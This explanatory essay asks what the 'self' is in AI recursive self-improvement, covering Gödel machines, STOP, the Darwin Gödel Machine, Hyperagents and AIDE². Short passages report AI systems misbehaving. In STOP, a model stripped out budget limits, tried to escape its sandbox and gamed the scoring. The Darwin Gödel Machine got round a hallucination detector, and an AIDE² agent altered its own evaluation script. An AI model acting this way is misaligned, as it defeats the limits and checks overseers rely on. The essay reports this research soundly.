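# What the "self" is in AI self-improvement: the frozen model, the model with its scaffold, or the whole AI lab

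## What can the "self" in AI self-improvement refer to?

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence is the idea that AI systems can help make AI systems better. It is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, when each round of improvement also makes the system better at producing the next one. The idea dates back to the 1960s and was only theoretical for most of that time. AI companies now use these terms for their own products, and people who follow the field disagree about whether self-improvement has begun. Much of that disagreement comes from the word "self". Some people mean a single neural network, others a network together with the software around it, and others a whole company.

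### One case, three readings

The Chinese AI company MiniMax had its model M2.7 improve a model's programming performance inside one of its own software setups. M2.7 ran for more than 100 rounds without human help. In each round it analysed failed attempts, planned a change, edited the setup's code, ran an evaluation, compared the results, and kept or reverted the change. The changes that worked were fairly ordinary engineering. M2.7 found better settings for how randomly each next word is chosen, wrote more specific workflow guidelines, and added a check for agents stuck in a loop. Performance on MiniMax's internal evaluation sets rose by 30%.

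M2.7 also has a job in the company. As reported in The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, an agent system that it set up does literature research, experiment tracking, debugging and code fixes as part of the daily work of MiniMax's reinforcement learning team. (Reinforcement learning is a way of training models by rewarding good results.)

Whether anything improved itself depends on what the "self" is. If the self is the neural network, nothing did, at least during the 100 rounds, because all the changes were outside the network. If the self is the network plus its software, it did improve, and an AI made the edits. If the self is MiniMax, the experiment is a small part of a larger process in which the company uses its current model to help build the next one.

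The companies' own wording doesn't settle what the "self" is. MiniMax's model card lists the scaffold experiment under "model self-evolution", along with the model's updates to its own memory and the skills it built for training experiments. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* calls OpenAI's coding model "instrumental in creating itself". The team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Strictly speaking, early versions helped people finish a later one. The word "itself" fits if all the versions count as one thing, which is a natural but optional way to treat a product with one name.

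### The parts and the roles

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights. The developer can then run the model millions of times without changing them, and a model whose weights stay fixed like this is called frozen. A frozen model can still behave very differently depending on its input.

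The scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is the software that controls what goes into the model and what happens to its output. It includes prompts, memory files, tests, tools such as a code editor, and the code that calls the model repeatedly. An agent is a model and a scaffold working together on a task over many steps. An AI lab is a company that develops AI, including its staff, models, computers, data and procedures. A successor model is one that a lab builds with the help of an earlier model.

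Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November 2026, put most of these parts into symbols. They write an agent at version *k* as

$$A^{(k)} = (M^{(k)}, H^{(k)}; E^{(k)})$$

where *M* is the model, *H* the harness and *E* the environment, meaning the tasks and conditions in which the agent works. One step of improvement is then

$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

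Here *X* is the target being changed, *I* is the improver that changes it, and Φ is the feedback that guides the change. The subscript *k* on *I* indicates that the improver can also change from one version to the next. If *I* is the same at version 50 as it was at version 1, the system has improved, but its ability to make improvements has not.

In Liu and colleagues' account, the improver also judges candidate changes and selects among them. It is useful to assign that job to a separate evaluator, meaning the test, measure or person that decides whether a change stays. The improver and the evaluator are often different. M2.7, for example, proposed the edits and applied the rule for keeping them, but the scores came from MiniMax's evaluation sets, which the loop did not change.

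These roles give a basic test for any claim of self-improvement, which is whether the improver goes on to work with the part it changed. A model that designs a better drug or edits another agent's scaffold fails this test because the change doesn't affect its own later work. MiniMax's M2.7 passes if it did its later rounds from inside the scaffold it was editing, since a good edit in round 10 could then help in round 11. If it edited from outside, round 100 began with the same improver as round 1. A company can also pass the test, though more slowly, if its research team works faster with the agent and trains a better successor.

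A change that feeds back into a system may still not make the system better at improving itself. An agent can get better at fixing bugs without getting better at redesigning agents. Liu and colleagues point out that a series of ever stronger agents doesn't show that the mechanism producing them has become stronger. One of their examples is AIDE², which accumulates rewrites of a research agent while the outer program that proposes them stays the same throughout the main run.

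### How the founding texts drew the unit

Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects the terms and definitions of 28 publications, from 1965 to June 2026. In the earliest, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Each machine designs a different one and doesn't have to alter itself, so the "self" that improves is a line of machines, or perhaps the technology as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes this reading, treating Good's idea as feedback in technological development that could just as well run through a mix of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers.

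Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, shifted the unit of improvement to the AI's own thinking processes. In a 2007 text, he described a "seed AI", which Cunningham quotes as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". A seed AI would understand its own design well enough to rework how it thinks, then use the reworked processes for the next round of redesign. Human programmers would do most of the work early on and less later.

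Yudkowsky also drew a still useful distinction between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, an improver of roughly constant ability works on a growing stock of material. Human culture is the standard example, because knowledge accumulated at an increasing rate while the brains producing it stayed much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the material directly change the intelligence of whatever is making them. A frozen model that keeps revising its scaffold looks much like the weak kind, but the match is imperfect because a better scaffold can make the same weights more effective at revising.

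The strictest version came from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, provided that it first proves the rewrite useful. The initial software, *p*, has two parts. One deals with the outside world and may be quite poor at it. The other is a proof searcher, which generates pairs: a candidate program called *switchprog*, and an attempted proof that running *switchprog* now would be a good idea. The machine starts with axioms describing its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function *u* that measures expected future success and counts the cost of computation. What it has to prove, in simplified form, is

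$$u(\text{run } switchprog \text{ now}) > u(\text{leave } p \text{ as it is and keep searching})$$

Leaving *p* alone lets the search continue, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite that the searcher might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for another rewrite, which is why Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function.

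Once the machine has such a proof, it runs *switchprog*, which may replace anything in *p*, including the proof searcher. A typical rewrite would double the speed of one of the searcher's own subroutines. The machine would only need to show that the gain over its remaining lifetime exceeds the small loss from switching, without calculating exact utilities. In terms of the three roles, the improver, the target and the routine that checks the proofs are all the same body of code. A proof that a change is useful also covers its effect on all later changes, which is why Schmidhuber describes the levels of "improving the improver" as collapsed into one.

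A Gödel machine can't rewrite the parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. It must also skip any improvement that it can't prove is useful, however good, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Limited time and memory make this restriction much more severe. The systems people have built don't require proof. The Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine, two programs that edit their own scaffolds, use test scores instead.

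These texts assume that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis" in 2010. If this is true, any increase in intelligence more or less automatically makes the improver better at improving, and it hardly matters which unit counts as the "self". Otherwise, one has to find out which part changed and how that part affects the next round of improvement.

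After Chalmers, the unit widens again. In Cunningham's collection, Holden Karnofsky's 2021 term for AI that automates research covers "either a single system or a collection of systems". The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023) describe automated research as the point at which "machines can self-improve", where the self seems to be machines in general. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) define their threshold in terms of a company, as AI that could replace each of the company's human researchers with 30 equally capable systems thinking 30 times as fast. By 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark were using "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops "its own successor" with full autonomy, and Clark had added a "prosaic" sense, in which the labs' own productivity compounds. Cunningham found that most of the terms in the collection were used only by the people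 who coined them.

Everyday usage has changed in the same way. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further, defining RSI as AI helping with its own research and development and leaving "self" with little meaning. It explains in a footnote that "self" is meant "in a purely structural way": the process refers back to itself, and could equally be called "auto-improvement". This definition leaves open what has to stay the same from one round to the next.

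### Recent attempts to separate the meanings

Several writers have tried to clarify the term by splitting it into narrower meanings. A common split in online discussion is by where the improvement happens, which can be in the scaffold, in the research process that produces models, or in the model's internals. Others distinguish only between an AI that changes itself and an AI that does AI research.

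Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that the term originally meant an AI instance rewriting the algorithm it is running on, citing Yudkowsky's 2008 phrase "rewriting your own source code in RAM". Lermen considers automated AI research a different activity because current models have no special insight into their own workings. A model assigned to improve models would curate data, tune parameters and build training environments, much as human researchers do. Lermen seems right about the term, but the idea behind it has more mixed origins. The machine Good described in 1965 designs other machines, which is closer to the automated research that Lermen wants to keep separate.

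The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* similarly distinguishes "easy" from "hard" RSI. In easy RSI, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In hard RSI, an AI turns itself into a more efficient system with the same memories and goals, by some means other than changing the values of its weights. The post's example of hard RSI, which it acknowledges is unrealistic, is a language model that replaces one type of internal layer with another and somehow avoids damage. According to a reply in the thread, GPT-5 training GPT-6 would be easy RSI, while GPT-5 becoming something else without losing the information stored in its weights would be hard RSI.

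Another post, *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI*, sorts cases by whether the entity doing the thinking is also the one working out how to improve it. In the introspective kind, an AI observes and modifies its own cognitive processes in ways nobody could from outside. In the extrospective kind, AIs do the research tasks that people do now.

All three writers make this distinction because they think conclusions about one kind of self-improvement don't carry over to the other. Lermen thinks true self-modification would very probably lead to a fast takeoff, a rapid jump in AI capability, and expects automated research to have slower feedback. The introspective/extrospective post argues that when separate AIs do the research, people can monitor the channels through which information passes between them. The easy/hard post argues that an AI that only modifies itself creates no successor,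 so it doesn't risk building one with different goals. None of these arguments is backed by measurements, and the contrast can be overstated. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, and thinks both paths lead to the same bad outcome.

Commenters on the two posts questioned the distinctions themselves. One called easy and hard RSI a continuum, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already writes most of the code used to improve Claude Code, and asked how far out of the loop people have to be before it counts. Another couldn't see how creating "a new version of itself" differs from creating a successor. The only answer in the thread is that a new version keeps its memories and goals. This makes identity depend on what survives the change, so someone would have to specify how much must survive.

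The other post's author and a commenter disagreed about whether self-play, in which a model generates its own practice material by playing against itself, counts as RSI. The author wouldn't count it if the results only go into ordinary weight updates. The commenter would, because the model learns from its own output and the training signal has no outside source. Another commenter doubted that introspection by a single running model amounts to much, because the model's reasoning goes back into the same mechanism for producing the next word, and that mechanism doesn't change until someone trains the model further.

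The hardest case for all these schemes is an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The introspective/extrospective post classes this as extrospective, along with ordinary research. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) ranks four layers that a system might modify, from least to most fundamental: prompts, memory and skills, weights, and scaffold code. The easy/hard scheme has no obvious place for a scaffold rewrite. If the self is the agent, the rewrite might literally meet the definition of hard RSI, because the agent becomes more efficient, its weights lose nothing and it can keep its memory files. That can't be the intended reading, because the easy/hard post suggests that hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks. The definition works only if the self is the model, which is the point in dispute.

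Other classifications avoid the problem by not asking what the self is. Zhang and colleagues relay a three-level scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is self-modification, which need not improve anything, as when a virus alters its own code. Weak recursive self-improvement (RSI) improves performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the ability to improve, and Zhang and colleagues think no deployed system has convincingly reached it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) sorts changes by how long they last and what they affect. It separates revisions that vanish at the end of an episode, updates that persist into later use, and changes to the procedures that produce or admit future updates.

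The roadmap by Liu and colleagues is the most detailed of these. It has two axes. "What improves" ranges from a single output, through the model, the harness and the environment, to the improver itself. "Who drives it" is the source of the feedback, which may be people, results from the environment, AI judges, or a feedback mechanism that itself changes with experience. In MiniMax's experiment, the harness improved and the environment drove the improvement, since test scores decided which changes were kept. Separating the axes is helpful because people often treat more automation as more recursion, though a loop can run without supervision and leave its improver unchanged. The roadmap's list of targets omits staff, computers and budgets, so it describes the lab only to the extent that the lab can be treated as an improver.

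Nearly all of these writers agree that repeated improvement is recursive only if the gains reach whatever produces the next gains. They disagree about whether the gains must also go to the same entity that made them. Lermen and the two forum posts treat this question as important. *From AGI to ASI* and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* require only that the process as a whole improve itself, although the latter adds that anyone who claims recursive improvement has to specify how much people are involved, and where.

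The table lists the main candidates for the self. One of them, a program that rewrites all of its own code, so far exists only in theory.

| Unit | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, taken alone | Its output on the current task | The weights |
| Agent with a frozen model | Prompts, tools, memory, control code | The weights, and usually the evaluator |
| Model that trains on its own output | The weights | Usually the training method and the network's design |
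| Program that rewrites all its code (seed AI, Gödel machine) | Any of the software, including the improver | The hardware and whatever it reserves |
| AI lab | Models, scaffolds, data, procedures, staff, computers | Nothing inside the lab by definition; outside suppliers and laws are not part of the unit |

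## What changes when an agent rewrites its own scaffold?

A scaffold is ordinary code, and language models write code well, so a developer can ask an agent to improve its own scaffold. Four systems from 2023 to 2026 do some version of this, all with frozen models. They differ in how much of the improving procedure the AI can edit, and in whether the code produced in one round does the editing in the next.

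### STOP: an improver run on itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from an improver whose only job is to make other programs better. It takes three inputs: a piece of code *s*, a utility function *u* that scores such code, and a language model *L*. It returns a new version,

$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

which ideally scores much higher. The researchers wrote the first one, the seed improver $I_0$, by hand and kept it short. It asks the language model for several candidate improvements to *s*, scores each with *u*, and returns the best.

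An improver is also a piece of code, so it can take the place of *s*. It then needs a score of its own. Zelikman and colleagues judge an improver by the quality of what it produces, averaged over a set *D* of ordinary programming tasks, and call this the meta-utility:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u(I(u, s, L))$$

Each round runs the current improver on its own source code, with the meta-utility as the score to raise:

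$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

In round 1, the seed prompts the model for better versions of the seed, tests them on the tasks and returns the best one. In round 2, that version searches for better versions of itself, possibly by a quite different method.

The improver and the target are therefore the same program. People fixed one part of the evaluator, the meta-utility, but the model can revise the code that compares candidates and picks a winner, because that code is part of the improver. Each round's output becomes the next improver without an outside check that compares $I_t$ with $I_{t-1}$, so one bad round can spoil the rounds after it. None of the three later systems gives the AI this much control over selection in its main experiments. People also fixed the language model, the tasks, the budget for model calls and the number of rounds. Because the language model doesn't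 change, Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full RSI.

The main test task was learning parity with noise. A program is given strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A few labels are wrong, and the program has to label new strings. With GPT-4, the seed improver started at about 61% accuracy, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. A simple method that repeatedly prompted for improvements until the budget ran out scored 64.2%. GPT-4 wasn't shown the parity problem while rewriting the improver, because the prompt had only blanks where the task would go, so it couldn't tailor the code to that problem directly. It mostly reinvented standard search methods. After ten rounds, one improver kept the three best solutions found so far, alternated between refining them and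 trying something new, and stopped after repeated failures.

With weaker models, the improver got worse on average. GPT-3.5 began ahead of GPT-4, at 65%, but its average fell over the rounds, and only 12% of its 25 runs gained at least 3%. Its ideas were reasonable, but it often implemented them incorrectly. Some of its edits damaged the improver's own code, and other runs ended with an improver that returned its input unchanged, which stopped all progress. Mixtral, an open-weight model, declined more slowly, partly because many of its edits were too small to do harm. The loop, the seed and the scoring were the same in every case, so the difference came from the frozen model. STOP therefore depends on the model's weights to find improvements, even though it stores them in code.

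Zelikman and colleagues also took an improver after four rounds on noisy parity and ran it, unchanged, on five new tasks. It beat the seed on all of them. On 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on a version of the quadratic assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. These are all ordinary tasks, so the test doesn't show that the improver got better at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues warn that better problem-solving need not imply this.

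The model could edit some of what the researchers meant to keep fixed. They first wrote the budget limits into the seed improver's text, but the model often removed them "for simplification". When nothing else enforced the limits, programs that ignored them scored higher and were selected. In 10,000 separate rewrites of the seed, GPT-4 tried to run code outside the sandbox, a restricted environment for untested programs, 0.42% of the time, and an explicit warning didn't lower the rate. Another program returned its answers in an unexpected format, so the scoring formula gave it an accuracy of over 1,000%.

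### The Darwin Gödel Machine: a family tree of agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine moves selection out of the agent's reach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a single plain coding agent, made of a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best odds, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
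2. A diagnosis step reads the parent's benchmark logs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal like any other programming job and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding benchmark, starting with ten tasks and getting more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

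The parent agent is the improver, its own code is the target, and the benchmark is the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues chose coding tests because rewriting an agent is a coding task. If a higher score means an agent is better at coding, it should also mean the agent is better at editing itself, so one score can measure both. They describe this as a key assumption, and the benchmark doesn't test it separately.

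After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, which involve changing code in real Python projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, a separate run went from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a human engineer might make. The original editing tool could only handle whole files, and the new version could show selected lines and replace a piece of text. The agent also began to make several attempts at a task and use another model call to choose among them. Twice in the best agent's ancestry, an agent scored below its parent, so always keeping only the highest scorer would have eliminated that line.

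People set the models, benchmarks, archive rules, parent selection and number of rounds, and agents could not change these or the diagnosis step.

To find out how much the self-editing contributes, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved successors, made every change. Progress came early and then tapered off. The best agent from this version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, according to the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"). An improver that never changed therefore produced 19 of the 30 points of improvement. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11, so the recursive part accounts for about a third of the gain. Another version, which had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, also did worse than the full system. Part of the gain therefore came from a search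 procedure that people wrote and the agents couldn't change.

The other informative test put different models into the finished scaffold:

| Model | SWE-bench, original scaffold | SWE-bench, evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Neither o3-mini nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part in the SWE-bench run, but both did much better with the scaffold it produced. The gain must therefore come from the code, the only thing that was transferred. Its size still depends on the model, since o3-mini gained 10 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40.5. In the original scaffold, the newer Sonnet did no better than the older one, which suggests that poor tools were holding both back. The run seems to have improved a set of tools that stronger models get more out of.

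The scaffold's gains also carried over between benchmarks, though unevenly. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the starting agent.

In the Polyglot run, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit their own scaffolds and o3-mini to take the test. The scaffold was the same for both tasks, so if the experiment had a single "self", it was the scaffold.

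### Hyperagents: the improving procedure becomes editable

Jenny Zhang and a partly different team then worked on the diagnosis step. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written this step for coding agents, and its fixed design limited what the system could try. The use of the benchmark also rested on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks gets better at rewriting its own code. That assumption is a problem outside programming, since getting better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its code.

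*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work that the benchmark scores. The meta agent edits the program and may change any part of it, including its own instructions and methods. It receives the location of the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left. The archive and parent selection come from the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the improver is now the parent's meta agent and the target is the whole program.

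The researchers started with a minimal program and ran each method five times. Over 100 rounds, the system worked jointly on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. On unseen test tasks, the median score rose from 0.0 to 0.710 for paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 for robotics. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the gains were similar to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

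With the original meta agent frozen, the system scored 0.0 on paper review and 0.213 on robotics. Editing the improver seems to matter far more here than in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a fixed improver produced most of the improvement. This is probably because the Darwin Gödel Machine started with a diagnosis step that people had designed for its task. When the researchers rewrote that step by hand for each new domain, the older system scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant. The editable procedure did about as well as a fixed one customised by a person, so its clear benefit was saving that person's work.

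*Hyperagents* also contains the most direct measurement of an improver in any of the four systems. The researchers take a meta agent *M* and a task agent *A*, freeze *M*, and let it produce up to *k* new task agents. The gain in test score is

$$\text{imp@}k = \text{score}(\text{best new agent}) - \text{score}(A)$$

where a separate validation score picks the best new agent. Because *M* can't change during the test, the result depends on how good an improver it already is.

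Zhang and colleagues tested transfer on a third domain, grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems. The original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0 in 50 rounds, while programs that had evolved on paper review and robotics gained 0.630. The researchers also transferred the evolved meta agent and task agent separately. The meta agent alone gained 0.620 and the task agent alone gained 0.100, so the ability that carried over was almost entirely in the meta agent, the code that makes changes. That code included a log that compared scores across generations and a memory file with notes on what had gone wrong and what to try next.

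This is good evidence that a system with a frozen model can get better at improving agents, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. The starting task agent scored zero in both mathematics grading and paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format. A meta agent can produce a large gain by fixing the format, and some of the 0.630 must come from that. The benefit of earlier experience was also unclear in a longer comparison. After 200 rounds of changes to the meta agents, the programs with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. Experience helped the programs improve faster at first, but didn't clearly raise their final scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wen (2026), similarly concludes that systems can improve how they produce updates in limited settings, but that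 nobody has shown reliable acceleration.

The meta agent still could not change the models, the tasks, the scoring or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents, all of which people had fixed. The researchers cite stability and safety as reasons for keeping the outer process fixed, and they report early trials in which the system also revised parent selection. Fixed scoring may eventually limit improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a given test can distinguish.

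### AIDE²: one agent rewrites another

Weco, a company that sells an AI research agent, announced AIDE² on 14 July 2026. It called the result the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works (Noqta, *AIDE²*, 2026). In September, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account and described a system with two loops.

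In the inner loop, a research agent gets a piece of code and a score to raise, and keeps proposing new versions of the code until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the results and rewrites the first agent's scaffold. The rewritten agent then does a full set of research tasks, and it replaces the current agent if its grade is higher. The grade is the average score of its submitted solutions on private data. While it works, the inner agent sees only a separate public score. Grading on private data affected which rewrites were kept, since about a quarter of the graded rewrites that failed had a higher public score than the current agent but a lower private one.

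The outer agent is Weco's production agent, which people engineered over two years, and it runs on Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agent started as a stripped-down version of AIDE, Weco's original agent, and runs on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. People chose both models, the outer agent, the tasks, the spending limits and the rule for replacing the inner agent, and kept them fixed. The tasks covered machine learning, competition-style algorithms and the design of scaffolds for other AI systems.

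The main run lasted eight days without human involvement. The outer agent made 99 proposals and seven of them were accepted improvements, the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the production agent's 0.749. Two further runs produced two and four accepted versions. Since the system selects on this grade, the better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the run:

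| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests), performance score | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests), percentile from 0 to 1 | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research), improvement | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting), gain in skill | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

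The final agent clearly beats its starting point. Its lead over the production agent is large on ALE-Bench and the weather task, but about the size of the noise on the other two. The production agent was a weak baseline on ALE-Bench, where it did no better than the stripped-down starting agent.

Most of the changes were to search and memory. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put the full history of the run into most of its prompts. The final agent rotated among five strategies, tried a new one on its best solution every five steps, and worked from a short summary. By the end of a run, this made its prompts about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks, which leaves more of a fixed budget for attempts.

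As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the benefit carried over to other models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting scaffold. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, where the difference for Fable 5 was within the noise. A better scaffold can make up for a weaker model on some tasks, but it doesn't always help a strong model much.

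Selecting on test scores can also reward cheating. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 recounts that the Darwin Gödel Machine, when its goal was to reduce false statements, sometimes found ways around the detector. By contrast, AIDE² less often produced code that looked fast in the test but lost most of that speed in real use. The share of such cases fell from 55% to 32% on a set of chip-programming tasks it had not trained on. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites were responsible.

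The private scoring script for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed. One of the accepted changes, a patch in the final agent, prevents this. The repair was sensible, but it means an agent under evaluation changed how its own evaluation ran.

### Does "self" fit when one agent edits another?

Section 1's test was whether the improver then uses the part it changed. In the main AIDE² run it doesn't, because the outer agent never changes. The seven improvements made the next rewrite easier to find only by giving the outer agent better code to start from.

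Srikanth and colleagues justify the term differently. They call their loop recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But this only means that the target carries over from round to round, which is also true when a programmer revises the same program every day. In their review of earlier research, Srikanth and colleagues draw a stricter distinction between self-referential systems and work in which the scaffold being improved is separate from the procedure improving it. The main run looks like the latter.

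The use of two models is a weaker objection, since the Darwin Gödel Machine also used two on Polyglot. A system can rewrite itself by making a modified copy, as long as that copy can later make edits with its new tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps each parent unchanged in the archive, and the modified offspring can later become a parent. In AIDE², the offspring never does the editing during the main run.

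The best argument for the word "self" is that the two agents share a design, so an improved inner agent could take over the outer role. Srikanth and colleagues tried this in what they call the ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had it drive three new runs of 50 steps each, starting from its own code. The production agent drove three runs of the same length from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The evolved agent got close to its final level after roughly 20 steps and the production agent after roughly 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to draw a conclusion, and more runs would have cost too much.

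In these later runs the word "self" fits, at least at the start, because an agent is editing a copy of its own scaffold. But the outer agent stays unchanged for all 50 steps, so even here the improvements don't feed back into the editing. The test does show that the evolved agent can do the editing about as well as the agent that produced it, but recursive improvement in the stricter sense would require it to do better.

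Weco's scale for self-improvement has four levels, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. At Level 0, an AI can run the loop, but people would make faster progress by hand. At Level 1, self-improvement gives a better return than human research and development. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements, and Level 3 requires progress to keep speeding up on the same budget. Weco claims Level 1 for AIDE² but not Level 2, because the end result in the ignition test was no higher.

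Level 1 is a claim about cost, so it can be true whether or not anything improved itself. The evidence for it is a comparison between eight days of computing and two years of engineering, which somewhat understates the work behind the eight-day run. The production agent that lost the comparison also proposed the changes, so the run depended on the same two years of engineering. A company without such an agent could not have repeated it in eight days. The result still matters commercially, because it suggests that a good agent can find improvements its makers missed.

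The table sets out the roles in the main experiments.

| System | Improver | Target | Evaluator | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The current improver program | Its own code | Average score on programming tasks, with the improver's code picking the winner | Model, tasks, scoring function, budgets, number of rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A parent agent from the archive | The parent's code, as a new agent | Coding benchmark | Models, benchmark, diagnosis step, archive rules, choice of parents |
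| Hyperagents | The meta agent in a parent program | The whole program, including the meta agent | Benchmark for each domain | Models, tasks, scoring, archive rules, choice of parents |
| AIDE² | Weco's production agent | The scaffold of a separate research agent | Average private score within a spending limit | Both models, the outer agent, tasks, budgets, replacement rule |

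## Can a system improve itself while its model stays frozen?

The four systems just described changed their prompts, tools and control code, sometimes a great deal, but left the model's weights unchanged. People mostly agree on these facts, but they disagree about whether the scaffold is part of the self, and so about whether to call this self-improvement.

### The case for "no"

Zelikman and colleagues, who built STOP, write in their abstract that it "is not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model doesn't change. They contrast it with the systems Good and Schmidhuber had in mind, which were generally capable and were allowed to refine every aspect of their own code. STOP refines only the program that calls the model, and they call it a more modest application of the older idea.

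Some critics go further and argue that a prompt isn't part of the model, so a system that keeps rewriting its own instructions hasn't improved itself at all. Suppose an AI writes a story every day, criticises it, and edits the instructions for the next one. The stories may get better, but on this view the model writing them is the same and only its instructions have improved.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and graded answers, and the ability to run itself. Without any training, the model worked out what was causing its failures and edited the weights responsible. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself that solved almost nothing, restoring over 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks it had never seen. The paper describes this kind of self-rewriting as a necessary step toward RSI. If that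 is right, a system can't reach RSI by editing its scaffold alone.

The argument about prompts is that self-improvement requires the self to get better, and the frozen model is no better than before, so nothing has improved itself. This follows only if the model is the self, a premise that people seldom state.

The STOP disclaimer assumes only that the model is part of the self and that "full" self-improvement leaves every part open to change. By that standard, STOP and nearly every other system achieve only partial self-improvement. A model that trains on its own output usually keeps the same network design, and even a Gödel machine can't rewrite the clock in its hardware.

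### The case for "yes"

A language model on its own takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing afterwards. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey from July 2026, therefore define the agent as a pair,

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$$

where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. What the agent does next depends on both. They write the probability of an action *a* as

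$$\pi_{\theta_t, \Sigma_t}(a \mid X_t)$$

where *X* is the passing state of the current task, such as a half-finished plan. If the thing that acts in the world is the agent, then a lasting change to Σ is a change to the self, just as a change to θ would be.

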